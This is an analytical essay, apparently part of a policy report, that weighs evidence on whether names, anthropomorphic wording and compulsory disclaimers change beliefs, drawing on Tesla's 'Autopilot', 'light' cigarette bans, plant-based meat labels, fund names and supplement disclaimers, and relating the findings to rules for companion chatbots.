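Some campaigners want everyone, not only sellers, to stop describing AI in human terms. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) ask journalists, researchers and the public to avoid words that imply understanding, feeling or moral responsibility. For example, they would replace "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs".

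Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that describing a chatbot in human terms leads people to treat its output as if it came from someone with self-knowledge. When the social network X temporarily suspended its chatbot, Grok, users asked Grok why, and it gave conflicting explanations. X's owner, Elon Musk, then posted that Grok didn't know. In another case, a mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son had become manic and delusional, and it produced a long text in the style of a confession. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji think such a text can't be a real admission because it only resembles human error analysis.

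They also argue that human words shift blame. A headline saying that ChatGPT "encouraged" a man to isolate himself blames the software and draws attention away from the company that built it. This is a good point, but writers can address it and keep the verb. "OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him to isolate himself" names the company and still tells readers what the messages were like. Replacing "changed its mind" with "inconsistent outputs" loses information, because the new phrase doesn't distinguish a random contradiction from a reversal after the user objected.

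Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's argument that human words greatly exaggerate what AI can do has also dated quickly. Systems have improved a great deal during 2026, and mechanical words can now make them sound less capable than they are. A reader who underrates a system may fail to take precautions against it.

EPIC relies on persuasion, rather than law, to get people to use this vocabulary. Its model legislation, the People-First Chatbot Bill, aims to change what companies do by treating chatbots as products and making developers liable for the harm their chatbots cause.

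### A test of human-like descriptions

If human-like wording creates misplaced trust, people should trust a product more when its description uses it. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and 16 invented products, such as a legal adviser, a delivery truck and a tool for sorting email. Each product had two short descriptions, a human-like one that used words about thinking, acting, communicating or biology, and a plain one that avoided them. One plain description replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching".

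The researchers grouped the products into eight pairs of roughly similar kinds. Each participant saw every pair, with one product described in human-like terms and the other plainly, and chose which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better output, or both. The researchers randomised which product in each pair got the human-like description, so that a preference for a product would not be mistaken for a preference for the wording.

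Participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, when they thought of themselves as users. The figure was also 51% when they judged the output for users in general. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. With almost 5,000 choices, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, ignoring the fact that each person made several choices, so the experiment was large enough to detect quite a small overall preference.

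Some products differed from the average. People preferred the human-like description of personal assistants in both rounds of the study, even though the researchers used a different type of human-like vocabulary in each. In the first round, they preferred the plain description of military drones. Of the 32 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, and five did. The result for personal assistants is more believable because it appeared twice, and personal assistants are the products in the study closest to a chatbot.

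The design could not detect some of the effects that matter most for law, partly because it measured which product participants chose and not how much they trusted each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone trusts a hobby recommender 8 out of 10 and a stock-trading app 3 out of 10. If human-like wording raised the app's score to 4, they would still choose the recommender, and the survey would record no effect. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the lesser evil, but the survey still counted their choices as trust.

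Participants also never saw the products work. They made an instant choice from fewer than 80 words, so the experiment can't show whether human-like wording makes people slower to notice errors or more willing to follow bad advice. Participants weren't asked whether they thought a product understood anything. The result is evidence against the idea that human-like wording makes people pick a product, but a seller's wording could still affect how people use the product afterwards.

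Banks and Li's experiment with the Replika character Jackie fills a small part of this gap. Participants read a description of the chatbot and then talked with it, and the description still made a slight difference.

Inie and colleagues also found that some people didn't realise the plainly described products were AI. One wrote "I prefer this to AI" about a product that was AI. Another thought a legal tool would be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, when the researchers had only changed the name to "weighted networks". These people trusted the products more because the mechanical descriptions misled them. A law that required such language could reduce anthropomorphism but also hide from some customers that they were buying AI.

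### What "Autopilot" promised

Tesla's "Autopilot" is the best case for studying product names, because a regulator forced the company to stop using the word and researchers had already studied how drivers understood it. The feature steered the car and controlled its speed. It was a Level 2 system on the scale of driving automation set by SAE International, an engineering body, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time and be ready to take over.

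The name "Autopilot" overstated the car's competence without suggesting that it was human, since an aircraft's autopilot is also a machine. The Tesla evidence therefore supports rules against exaggerating what a product can do, such as the order against DoNotPay. It gives no reason to expect that banning an AI companion from saying "I missed you" would change what users believe about its feelings. The title "AI therapist" implies skill, as "Autopilot" did, but it also suggests somebody who listens and cares, and studies of cars can't measure the effect of that suggestion.

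In a 2018 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, *What's In A Name?*, 40% of Americans expected that systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves. That figure alone doesn't show whether the names caused this expectation, since people might have expected the same under any name.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey in which 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two names, drawn at random from five that carmakers were using for Level 2 systems. The interviewers did not name the brands or describe the systems, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). With "Autopilot", 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other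 names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). "Autopilot" had the highest figure for every risky behaviour in the survey, including texting and reading a book. Six per cent thought it would be all right to take a nap with "Autopilot", against 3% for the others.

Going by the names, more people thought hands-free driving was safe with Tesla's Autopilot than with Cadillac's Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, using a camera to check that they are looking ahead, while Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature".

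If Tesla had used one of the other names, and people had judged the feature as they judged the others, the share who thought hands-free driving was safe would have been at least 15 percentage points lower, though up to a third might still have thought so. Tesla's fame could also explain part of the gap. Respondents who had read about self-driving Teslas would probably have recognised "Autopilot" without hearing the brand, and renaming the feature would not have made them forget what they had read.

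Tesla objected that the survey was not representative of its owners or of people who had used the system, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*. The objection is fair if the survey is used to estimate how many Tesla drivers were confused. But advertising is also aimed at people who don't own the product yet, and the objection depends on the assumption that using the system corrects a driver's beliefs. An experiment on real roads gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

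### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never used a Level 2 system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, funded the study. All the drivers used the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half learned about the system under the name "AutonoDrive" and half under the name "DriveAssist", from a booklet, a video or a demonstration. They answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a highway.

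Both groups received the same safety information, none of it false, but with different emphasis. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head and used both hands to open a bottle of water, and the narrator hurried through the system's limits in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands on her lap near the wheel.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
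| Knew, after the drive, that the system did not detect cars alongside | 44% | 84% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake control when the system switched off | 23% | 6% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

The results for beliefs are the strongest. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, most of which the system probably couldn't handle. Yet 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention throughout. People can evidently know the general rule and still hold false beliefs about particular dangers, much as users of companion chatbots can know that a chatbot is software and still believe it suffers when they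 leave.

The driving results need more caution. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so time with hands off the wheel shows confidence rather than misuse. The slow reactions are more worrying, but the groups did not differ significantly when judged by the four-second limit the researchers had set for a safe response. A researcher in the passenger seat also told many slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest delays.

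Singer and Jenness changed the name, the tone, the pictures and the demonstrator's behaviour together, so they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this was due to the name. A smiling driver with her hands behind her head may well matter more than the word "AutonoDrive". If so, a rule that covered only the name would reduce overconfidence by less than the gap between the groups, while a rule against misleading marketing as a whole might close more of that gap. In the "AutonoDrive" group, 42% noticed that the name oversold the system, but the group as a whole was still overconfident. Noticing an exaggeration may not fully protect people from it, though the people who noticed may not have been the ones who were overconfident.

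Driving the car made both groups more confident, sometimes in beliefs that were wrong. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% did. Singer and Jenness suggest that the uneventful drive left a good impression and gave people no chance to discover their mistakes. They contrast this with a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which drivers encountered the limits of adaptive cruise control and their beliefs became more accurate. An accurate name may therefore help most at the start, and its effect may fade as months of smooth driving lead people to overestimate the system.

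Evidence on crashes is thinner still. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study in which some drivers read an introduction designed to raise their trust in a more automated, Level 3 car. These drivers looked away from the road for longer and were more likely to crash when the car handed back control in an emergency. The study varied the whole introduction, so again it isn't evidence about names alone. Real crashes are also hard to attribute to a name. Federal investigators found that Autopilot was on in a fatal Florida crash in March 2019 and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel, but these findings can't show whether the driver would have behaved differently if the feature had been called something else.

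### California's order to Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing that dated from May 2021 onwards, mostly on the company's website. The site also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and a judge heard the case in July 2025.

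In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both terms were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. By then Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

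The threat worked, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). A month without sales would have hurt Tesla, as demand for electric cars had plunged after key tax credits expired (Reuters, *Tesla avoids suspension by California regulator after corrective marketing changes*, 2026). The DMV had much more leverage over Tesla than the FTC had over DoNotPay with a $193,000 payment, but Tesla still used "Autopilot" for more than four years after the marketing at issue began.

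Besides changing its marketing, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January, which steered buyers towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). In February, it replaced Full Self-Driving's one-time price of $8,000 with a $99 monthly subscription. Like the bans on "light" cigarettes, the order removed a word but let the seller choose what to promote instead, and Tesla chose a product whose name, apart from "(Supervised)", promises more than "Autopilot" did.

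Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" may not do much. It means that drivers must pay attention, which nearly everyone in Singer and Jenness's trial already knew. The AutonoDrive group misjudged which dangers the car could handle, and "Full Self-Driving" seems likely to encourage the same mistake. This is a guess until somebody tests the name, which was not among the five in Teoh's survey.

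Asking drivers Teoh's questions again, with the new name included, would show whether their beliefs have changed, but the reason would be harder to identify. Tesla dropped Autopilot in every state at about the same time, so drivers outside California can't serve as a comparison group, and the product, its price and its name all changed within weeks. Many drivers also learned the word long ago, and the order applies to Tesla's marketing, not to what owners call the cars they already have.

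## Banned and restricted words on cigarettes, food and investment funds

Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" only in 2026, and nobody has yet measured what drivers believe without it. Many countries banned the words "light" and "mild" on cigarettes years ago, and researchers surveyed thousands of smokers before and after the bans. These surveys are probably the best evidence on what happens to a false belief when a law removes the word that encouraged it.

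A light cigarette has small holes in its filter that let in air. The air dilutes the smoke, so a testing machine measures less tar. Smokers compensate by taking more and bigger puffs, inhaling more deeply or covering the holes, and they end up with about as much tar and nicotine as from a regular cigarette. The danger is that someone who might have quit switches to a light brand instead.

Words such as "Light" on a cigarette pack influence people's choices. A systematic review, *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, describes three surveys that asked smokers which pack they would buy to reduce their health risk. The large majority picked packs marked "Light", "Mild" or "Ultra light". It seemed reasonable to expect that banning these words would weaken the belief that such cigarettes are less harmful.

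### Britain's ban

The European Union banned cigarette descriptors such as "light" from 30 September 2003. *What Happened to Smokers' Beliefs about Light Cigarettes* (Borland, Fong and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the ban in Britain with a yearly telephone survey that also covered the United States, Canada and Australia. Over four rounds, from late 2002 to late 2005, 15,450 adult smokers took part. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that light cigarettes are less harmful, deliver less tar and make it easier to quit. The study combined the three ratings into one score.

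The table gives the change in that score since 2002, adjusted for factors such as age, income and how much people smoked. A negative number means false beliefs weakened.

| Country | By 2004 | By late 2005 | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −0.15 | −0.05 | Ban in September 2003, with a television campaign |
| United States | −0.04 | −0.10 | No ban, but well-publicised lawsuits over light cigarettes |
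| Australia | +0.01 | −0.07 | Publicity in 2005, when the words began to disappear from packs |
| Canada | +0.04 | 0.00 | No ban; smokers held the beliefs least strongly at the start |

A year after the ban, false beliefs had fallen more in Britain than in any other country studied. Two years after it, they had partly returned, and the overall fall was no greater than in the United States, which had no ban. Even the largest of these changes was small on a scale from one to five.

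Borland and colleagues think publicity caused most of the fall in Britain. The television campaign explained the new law and stressed that all cigarettes are equally dangerous. It ran when the ban began, with a short reminder a few months later, and then stopped. The ban continued, so any fall it had caused should have lasted. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't prove this. They also can't explain why beliefs had not weakened by the summer of 2003, when some of the new packs were already on sale and the British press had been discussing the issue for months.

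The American lawsuits may have had the same effect as a campaign, so the British ban could have achieved something even if the fall was equal in both countries. An equal fall does show that a country could get the same result without a ban.

*Impact of the removal of misleading terms on cigarette pack* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2011) extended the survey to 2009 and to 21,613 smokers. Australia had also removed the words in 2006, and Canada in 2007. False beliefs declined in all four countries over the seven years. Britain and Australia, which both ran media campaigns alongside their bans, had marked falls that didn't last. Canada had no such fall after its ban.

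### The American ban and the Thai exception

The United States banned the words in June 2010 without a public education campaign, which makes it a better test of the ban alone. *US smokers' beliefs, experiences and perceptions of different cigarette variants* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2016) reports survey data on American smokers up to 2013. Their false beliefs weakened until about 2005, strengthened after 2006 as the lawsuits faded from the news, and then stayed level, with no clear change when the words disappeared. In 2013, 12% of smokers, or roughly five million people, still thought their own brand was less harmful than others.

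The ban didn't change what people smoked either. Alpert (2017) found that light cigarettes kept their market share. The proportion of smokers who used light, medium or ultralight brands fell from 61.6% before the ban to 56.4% after it, but it had already been falling, and the ban made no difference once the analysis allowed for that trend. The ban also didn't change the proportion of new smokers who started on light brands.

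The main evidence that such bans can work comes from Thailand. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* (Siahpush, Borland and colleagues, 2011) reports that 54% of Thai smokers agreed in 2006 that light cigarettes are less harmful. Thailand banned the word in March 2007, and the figure was 36% in 2008 and 39% in 2009. The researchers knew of no education campaign that could explain the drop, and the belief stayed fairly stable in neighbouring Malaysia. The proportion of Thai smokers who said they smoked light cigarettes also fell, from 35% to 23%.

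The fall was steepest among people with low incomes and little schooling. Siahpush and colleagues suggest that these smokers may depend more on the pack because they have fewer other sources of information. If so, banning a word may have the most effect on people who know little else about the product. But the size of the Thai effect is uncertain. Earlier research had put the share holding the belief at 43% in 2005, which would make the fall to 39% look minor, although Siahpush and colleagues' own comparison found very similar average agreement in 2005 and 2006. The belief was also more common among Thai smokers than Western smokers to begin with, so it had further to fall.

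### New names for the same cigarettes

The bans removed words but left the cigarettes on sale. Borland and colleagues describe how, in Britain, Marlboro replaced "Lights" with "Gold", Embassy replaced "Mild" with "Blue", and Silk Cut sold its "Ultra" variety as "Smooth". Shopkeepers often told customers which new name matched their old brand, and British packs still carried the machine-measured tar figures. Tesla made a similar substitution when it switched from promoting Autopilot to promoting Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

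Before the ban in the United States, Philip Morris put a notice on packs of Marlboro Lights, quoted by The Harvard Crimson, telling smokers that "your cigarette stays the same" and that they should ask in future for "Marlboro in the Gold Pack". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, soon stopped this, but smokers learned the colours anyway. Alpert cites a survey taken about a year after the ban in which 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% correctly named the colour of its pack.

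Colour can substitute for banned words partly because it affects how harmful cigarettes seem. *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention*, a review of research on plain packs, describes a British experiment in which people rated plain white packs as less harmful than ordinary branded packs, and plain brown packs as at least as harmful as the branded ones. A smoker in *Their Packaging Has Always Been Like a Power*, an American study of pack design, recalled that the companies had dropped the old words and said of strength, "now it's just indicated by color".

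Governments have tried to close these gaps. The FDA at first treated a renamed brand as a new product that needed its approval, but the companies sued, and a federal court ruled that a new label alone does not make a new product. *Cigarette brand diversity and price changes during the implementation of plain packaging* reports that British manufacturers renamed their products again when a 2014 EU directive prohibited further names, with Carlton Smooth Blue becoming Carlton Bright Blue. Uruguay went beyond banning words and allows each brand only one variety, so companies cannot use colours to distinguish varieties of the same brand.

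### The smoother smoke

Substitution can't be the whole explanation, because smokers also judge a cigarette by how it feels. Air from the filter holes cools the smoke and makes it less harsh. In all four countries in Borland and colleagues' survey, most smokers agreed that light cigarettes are smoother on the throat and chest, and this belief weakened no more in Britain than elsewhere. It was also closely correlated with the belief that light cigarettes are less harmful.

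The connection is even stronger in South Korea. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* analysed answers from 1,753 smokers in 2010. Smokers who thought light cigarettes were smoother had about 45 times the odds of thinking them less harmful, by far the strongest predictor in the study. The influence may partly run the other way, since people who think a cigarette is safer may also expect it to feel gentler. The study can't tell which belief came first, because smokers answered both questions in the same interview.

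The cigarettes do feel smoother, but smokers wrongly conclude from this that they are less harmful. Removing a word from the pack doesn't change the sensation, so smokers still have the same reason to draw that conclusion. To remove the sensation, a government would need a design rule for the filter.

The Thai results complicate this account. After the ban, the share of smokers who thought light cigarettes were smoother fell from 67% to 43%, though nobody reported that the cigarettes had changed. Either the word "light" had affected how the cigarettes felt to smokers, or some smokers had been repeating what the pack implied without comparing light and regular cigarettes.

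### Milk, steak and veggie burgers

Bans on cigarette wording targeted a belief that many smokers held, while laws on the names of plant-based food often target one that few shoppers seem to hold.

EU law has long reserved dairy names such as "milk" for dairy products, with limited exceptions. In July 2026 the EU extended this approach to meat. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* explains that the new regulation reserves the word "meat" and 31 other names, including "beef", "chicken", "bacon" and "steak". "Burger" and "sausage" were in earlier proposals but are not on the list, so a company may call a product a "veggie burger" but not a "plant-based steak". The rules apply from 19 August 2029, and shops may sell older stock until August 2032.

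The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two reasons for this. First, reserved names help consumers understand what their food contains. Second, livestock farmers are vulnerable to shocks and global competition, and the measure is part of a law meant to strengthen farmers' position. Parliament added the meat names during negotiations. In Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026), the British government says it knows of no public consultation on them.

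Most of the evidence on confusion comes from groups with an interest in the answer. *Large majority of Americans understand plant based meat labeling* (2024), a summary by the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternative proteins, describes a Cornell University experiment. Americans saw either a product called "Next Generation Meat: Plant-Based Beef Burger" or one without meat words in its name. Of those who saw the first, 88% thought it unlikely to have come from a cow, and they were no more likely than the other group to think their product did. Leaving out the meat words made people significantly more confused about how the product would taste and what to do with it.

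The Good Food Institute and the American cattle industry have read the industry's own survey in opposite ways. The Good Food Institute reports that 76% of respondents understood that "plant-based beef" contains no meat. Local broadcaster KLGR's report *NCBA researches confusion about plant based fake meat* says the cattle association stressed that fewer than half understood the term to mean entirely vegetarian or vegan. Both can be true if many people expect no meat but perhaps some egg or milk. The association also said that a third of consumers thought the products contained some real beef, which doesn't fit with the 76% unless the questions differed.

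The strongest evidence of confusion comes from *Examining the confusion of meat-like terminology* (2025), an experiment from Maastricht University. Participants sorted products into animal-based and plant-based, and they made significantly more mistakes with plant-based products that had meat-like names. They also took 116 milliseconds longer to answer. The researchers suggest that the name automatically prompts the wrong response, which interferes with the right one. The effect is real, but a rapid sorting task exaggerates how much it matters in a shop, where people can read the rest of the label and the product sits on a particular shelf. *Are consumers confused by meaty terms on plant based food*, from ProVeg, a group that campaigns for plant-based diets, reports that 3.6% of the people who chose plant-based nuggets over meat ones did so by mistake.

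If few shoppers are mistaken, a ban can remove little confusion, just as participants who already knew they were talking to a chatbot learned almost nothing new from an AI label. A small requirement might help the remaining few with less burden. According to *EU confusingly bans some "meaty" names for plant-based foods* (2026), a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, about 70% of consumers accept such names if the product is clearly labelled vegetarian or vegan.

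The regulation may even create some confusion, because it also bars the reserved names from meat grown from animal cells, which no company yet has permission to sell in the EU. A product grown from chicken cells could not be sold under the name "chicken", although shoppers who avoid chicken for medical or religious reasons would need to know what it was. Court rulings on food names raise separate questions about free speech.

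### Investment funds

Surveys of smokers measure beliefs and the food experiments mostly measure understanding, but research on fund names measures where people invest. In *Changing Names with Style*, Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) studied American mutual funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style, such as "growth" or "value". In the year after the change, these funds attracted on average 28% more new money than the researchers' model predicted, although their performance didn't improve.

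The funds attracted a similar amount of extra money whether or not they had changed their investments to fit the new name, so investors seem to have responded to the name without checking what the fund held. The funds chose when to rename, and extra marketing at the same time may explain part of the gain. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that changing a few words can change what people do.

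The United States had already begun to regulate these names. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, adopted in 2001, a fund whose name suggests a type of investment, such as a "bond fund", must put at least 80% of its assets into that type. The rule didn't cover "growth" and "value", which the SEC regarded as strategies. In 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, such as those containing "growth", "value" or terms about sustainability. In 2025 it postponed the compliance dates to June 2026 for large fund groups and December 2026 for smaller ones.

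The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has similar guidelines for environmental and social terms. A fund using one in its name must devote at least 80% of its investments to the corresponding goals and exclude certain companies. For words such as "sustainable", the exclusions cover many fossil-fuel producers. The guidelines have applied to existing funds since May 2025.

These rules tie a word to something an inspector can count, so a company may keep using the word by making it true. Similarly, the order against DoNotPay lets the company claim to match a lawyer if it has the evidence. Cigarette makers had no comparable option in practice, because no light cigarette was actually safer.

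Truthful names wouldn't have prevented everything Cooper and colleagues observed. Money also flowed to the renamed funds whose holdings matched their names, and these did no better afterwards. An 80% rule ensures that investors who want a fashionable style get it, but it doesn't make the style a good investment. Similarly, a chatbot that truthfully calls itself an "AI companion" could still be bad for someone.

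### From smooth smoke to a caring tone

A chatbot's fluent, caring tone could sustain the belief that it understands users, much as smooth smoke sustains the belief that a cigarette is less harmful. If a law stopped a company from calling its product a "friend" or "therapist", users would still get quick, attentive, sympathetic replies, and each reply could give them another reason to think the chatbot understood them. The company controls the tone, just as a cigarette maker controls the number of holes in a filter. The investment-advice experiment fits this comparison, because a friendly style made the chatbot seem more human-like while a human name had almost no effect.

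The comparison between cigarettes and chatbots is weakest on how much of the product wording rules can change. Such rules can't change a cigarette's smoke, but a chatbot's tone consists largely of words. Banning a chatbot from claiming to have missed the user would remove part of the experience itself, so wording rules could go further with chatbots than they did with cigarettes. They would still leave the speed of the replies, the memory of earlier conversations and the constant attention.

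Smoother cigarettes do not protect smokers' health, whereas a chatbot's warm manner can ease loneliness, at least for a while. A government could ban the filter holes that make smoke smoother without harming smokers' health, but a rule that made chatbots cold would take comfort away from people who understood what they were using. A chatbot's fluency can also mislead users, but fluent answers are often correct, so trusting them is not always a mistake.

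A chatbot can also correct a belief as soon as a user expresses it, which a cigarette pack can't do. Britain's campaign reached everyone at once and ended within months, and the false beliefs partly returned. If a user apologises for leaving a companion chatbot alone overnight, it could explain that no time passes for it between messages. Users might believe this more readily from a chatbot they already trust, or they might take it as another sign that their companion is considerate.

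## Compulsory disclaimers and warnings on supplements, medicines and investments

A law can also leave a seller's claim in place and require a disclaimer, a statement meant to limit what buyers infer from the claim. Identity notices work in much the same way. A companion chatbot keeps its affectionate manner, and the company adds that the chatbot isn't human. Supplements, mutual funds and antidepressants have carried compulsory statements for more than twenty years, and researchers have studied whether these statements work.

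### Missed, or dismissed as legal cover

In the United States, the manufacturer of a dietary supplement, not the FDA, is responsible for whether it is safe and effective. A 1994 law lets companies make certain claims, such as that a pill supports the immune system, if they add this disclaimer in bold type: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." According to the FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), companies must put the disclaimer beside the claim or link the two with a symbol such as an asterisk.

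In a 2015 *Health Affairs* article, Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond to this disclaimer. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either failed to notice it or reported that it hadn't changed their view of the product. When researchers randomly showed people products with or without the disclaimer, the two groups' perceptions differed little. Many people who saw the disclaimer still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product.

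In the largest survey in the review, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that appetite suppressants, herbal products and weight-loss supplements need government approval for effectiveness before sale. Users were no better informed than non-users, although they had presumably seen the disclaimer far more often.

The disclaimer's wording may be partly to blame. It refers to only one statement on the label, so a literal reader could conclude that the FDA has approved the pill and just hasn't checked that statement. Notices that a chatbot is an AI leave a similar gap, because a user can accept that a companion isn't human and still believe it cares.

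People who do notice a disclaimer may not take it seriously. MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, reports that many consumers in the reviewed studies dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". Their view is fairly reasonable, because words that every company making such a claim must print can't help a buyer tell a useful pill from a useless one. Identity notices will be just as uniform, and in the British experiment nearly everyone already knew what they were talking to.

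The FDA also requires the disclaimer on every label panel that carries such a claim. In its December 2025 letter, the agency admitted that it had rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement, and said it wouldn't enforce it while considering whether to remove it. The supplement industry's trade association, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, has since petitioned for a quick change to the rule (CRN (2026)). Because the requirement went largely unenforced, the poor results in the review aren't a fair test of repeating the disclaimer on every panel.

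### Understood but not applied

A reader can also understand a disclaimer without changing their opinion of the product. The FDA grades the evidence for claims that a food or supplement may reduce the risk of a disease, from A (scientists largely agree) to D (very weak). In its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, people saw claims about olive oil, omega-3 fatty acids or green tea with no disclaimer, a disclaimer in words or a letter grade.

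Participants rated the scientific evidence from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) and rated how likely the product was to reduce the risk of the disease. The table shows how the disclaimers on foods changed those ratings, compared with the same claim without a disclaimer. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Actual evidence | In words: rating of evidence | In words: belief in benefit | Letter grade: rating of evidence | Letter grade: belief in benefit |
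|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.83 | +0.13* | −0.23* | +0.92 |
| C | −1.35 | −0.14* | −1.22 | +0.54 |
| D (two claims) | −1.60 and −2.59 | −0.89 and −0.98 | −2.22 and −2.58 | −0.29* and −0.47 |

The C-level disclaimer in words lowered people's ratings of the evidence by 1.35 points but barely changed how likely they thought the food was to prevent the disease. A letter grade of C also lowered ratings of the evidence, but it made people think the food was more likely to work. Both disclaimers would have looked successful if people had been asked only about the evidence.

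Some supplement disclaimers even raised people's ratings of the evidence. A grade of B raised them by about half a point, and grades of A raised them by between 0.6 and 1.05 points. A higher rating for an A-level claim isn't misleading, since the evidence for it is strong, but the B grade had the opposite of its intended effect. People may have taken any grade as a sign that the government had examined and approved the product. This would fit MM+M's report that FDA approval, unlike the disclaimer, affected how safe people thought a supplement was.

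Average ratings can also hide a lot of confusion. Murphy (2005), in *Consumer Perceptions of Qualified Health Claims in Advertising*, an FTC working paper, tested advertisements and a fact sheet on 480 people in shopping malls. For an invented antioxidant pill, people on average correctly rated the evidence at level C, but about two-thirds of them rated it too high or too low. None of the disclaimers Murphy tested conveyed that evidence was as weak as level D, including the FDA's suggested wording, "Very limited and preliminary evidence suggests".

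The same thing happens with financial statements. IR Magazine describes a study in which people read a company's disappointing results along with its managers' optimistic forecasts. Some also read a 120-word legal disclaimer about the forecasts, which made them less enthusiastic about the company's future. But their estimates of what the company was worth were very similar to everyone else's.

### A stronger warning about past performance

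Mutual funds pool many people's money to buy shares and other investments. A fund that has recently beaten similar funds has mostly been lucky, and its luck rarely lasts. Fees reduce returns every year, so among similar funds the cheapest is usually the best choice. Fund companies still advertise their recent winners, and the SEC requires them to add a warning, with the standard wording "past performance does not guarantee future results".

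Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the required warning in an experiment and found it "completely ineffective". It reduced neither people's likelihood of investing in the advertised fund nor the returns they expected. A stronger warning, reproduced in Newall and Parker's *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, seemed to work much better. It begins "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future" and adds that funds that have beaten their peers generally don't do so again, and that strong performance is often a matter of chance.

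*Fooled by Success*, by Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, examines why the standard warning in fund advertisements fails. In one experiment, people chose between two invented funds with equal average returns, one whose returns had risen steadily and one whose returns showed no pattern. Across the experiments, people preferred funds with longer runs of rising returns even when the advertisement carried the warning, which they understood but misapplied.

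The American Marketing Association's (2021) summary of the research says that readers take the standard disclaimer to mean that past performance, though no guarantee, is still a helpful guide. Ordinary English encourages this reading, since "a degree doesn't guarantee a job" usually implies that a degree helps. Johnson and colleagues' alternative, quoted by USC Marshall, tells people that funds can't do better than luck and adds, "So their past performance is irrelevant." This wording weakened people's preference for funds with long runs. A document on the SEC's website now acknowledges that the standard disclaimer can be ineffective.

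Stronger wording works only by making a bolder claim, and that claim has to be true. Economists have decades of data on fund returns, yet "cannot perform any better than luck" still slightly overstates the evidence, since Johnson and colleagues cite some research that found lasting differences between funds. A flat statement that a chatbot has no feelings would overstate the evidence more, but a company could be just as blunt about what the program does between conversations, because it can check that.

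### Naming a better choice

Telling people to ignore something doesn't tell them what to do instead. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) tested whether this matters. In three experiments, 1,600 Americans each made 60 choices between two simulated funds, with each choice representing a month of investing. Both funds followed real stock-market returns with random ups and downs added, and differed on average only in their fees. Participants saw both funds' returns after every choice and received a bonus based on their choices.

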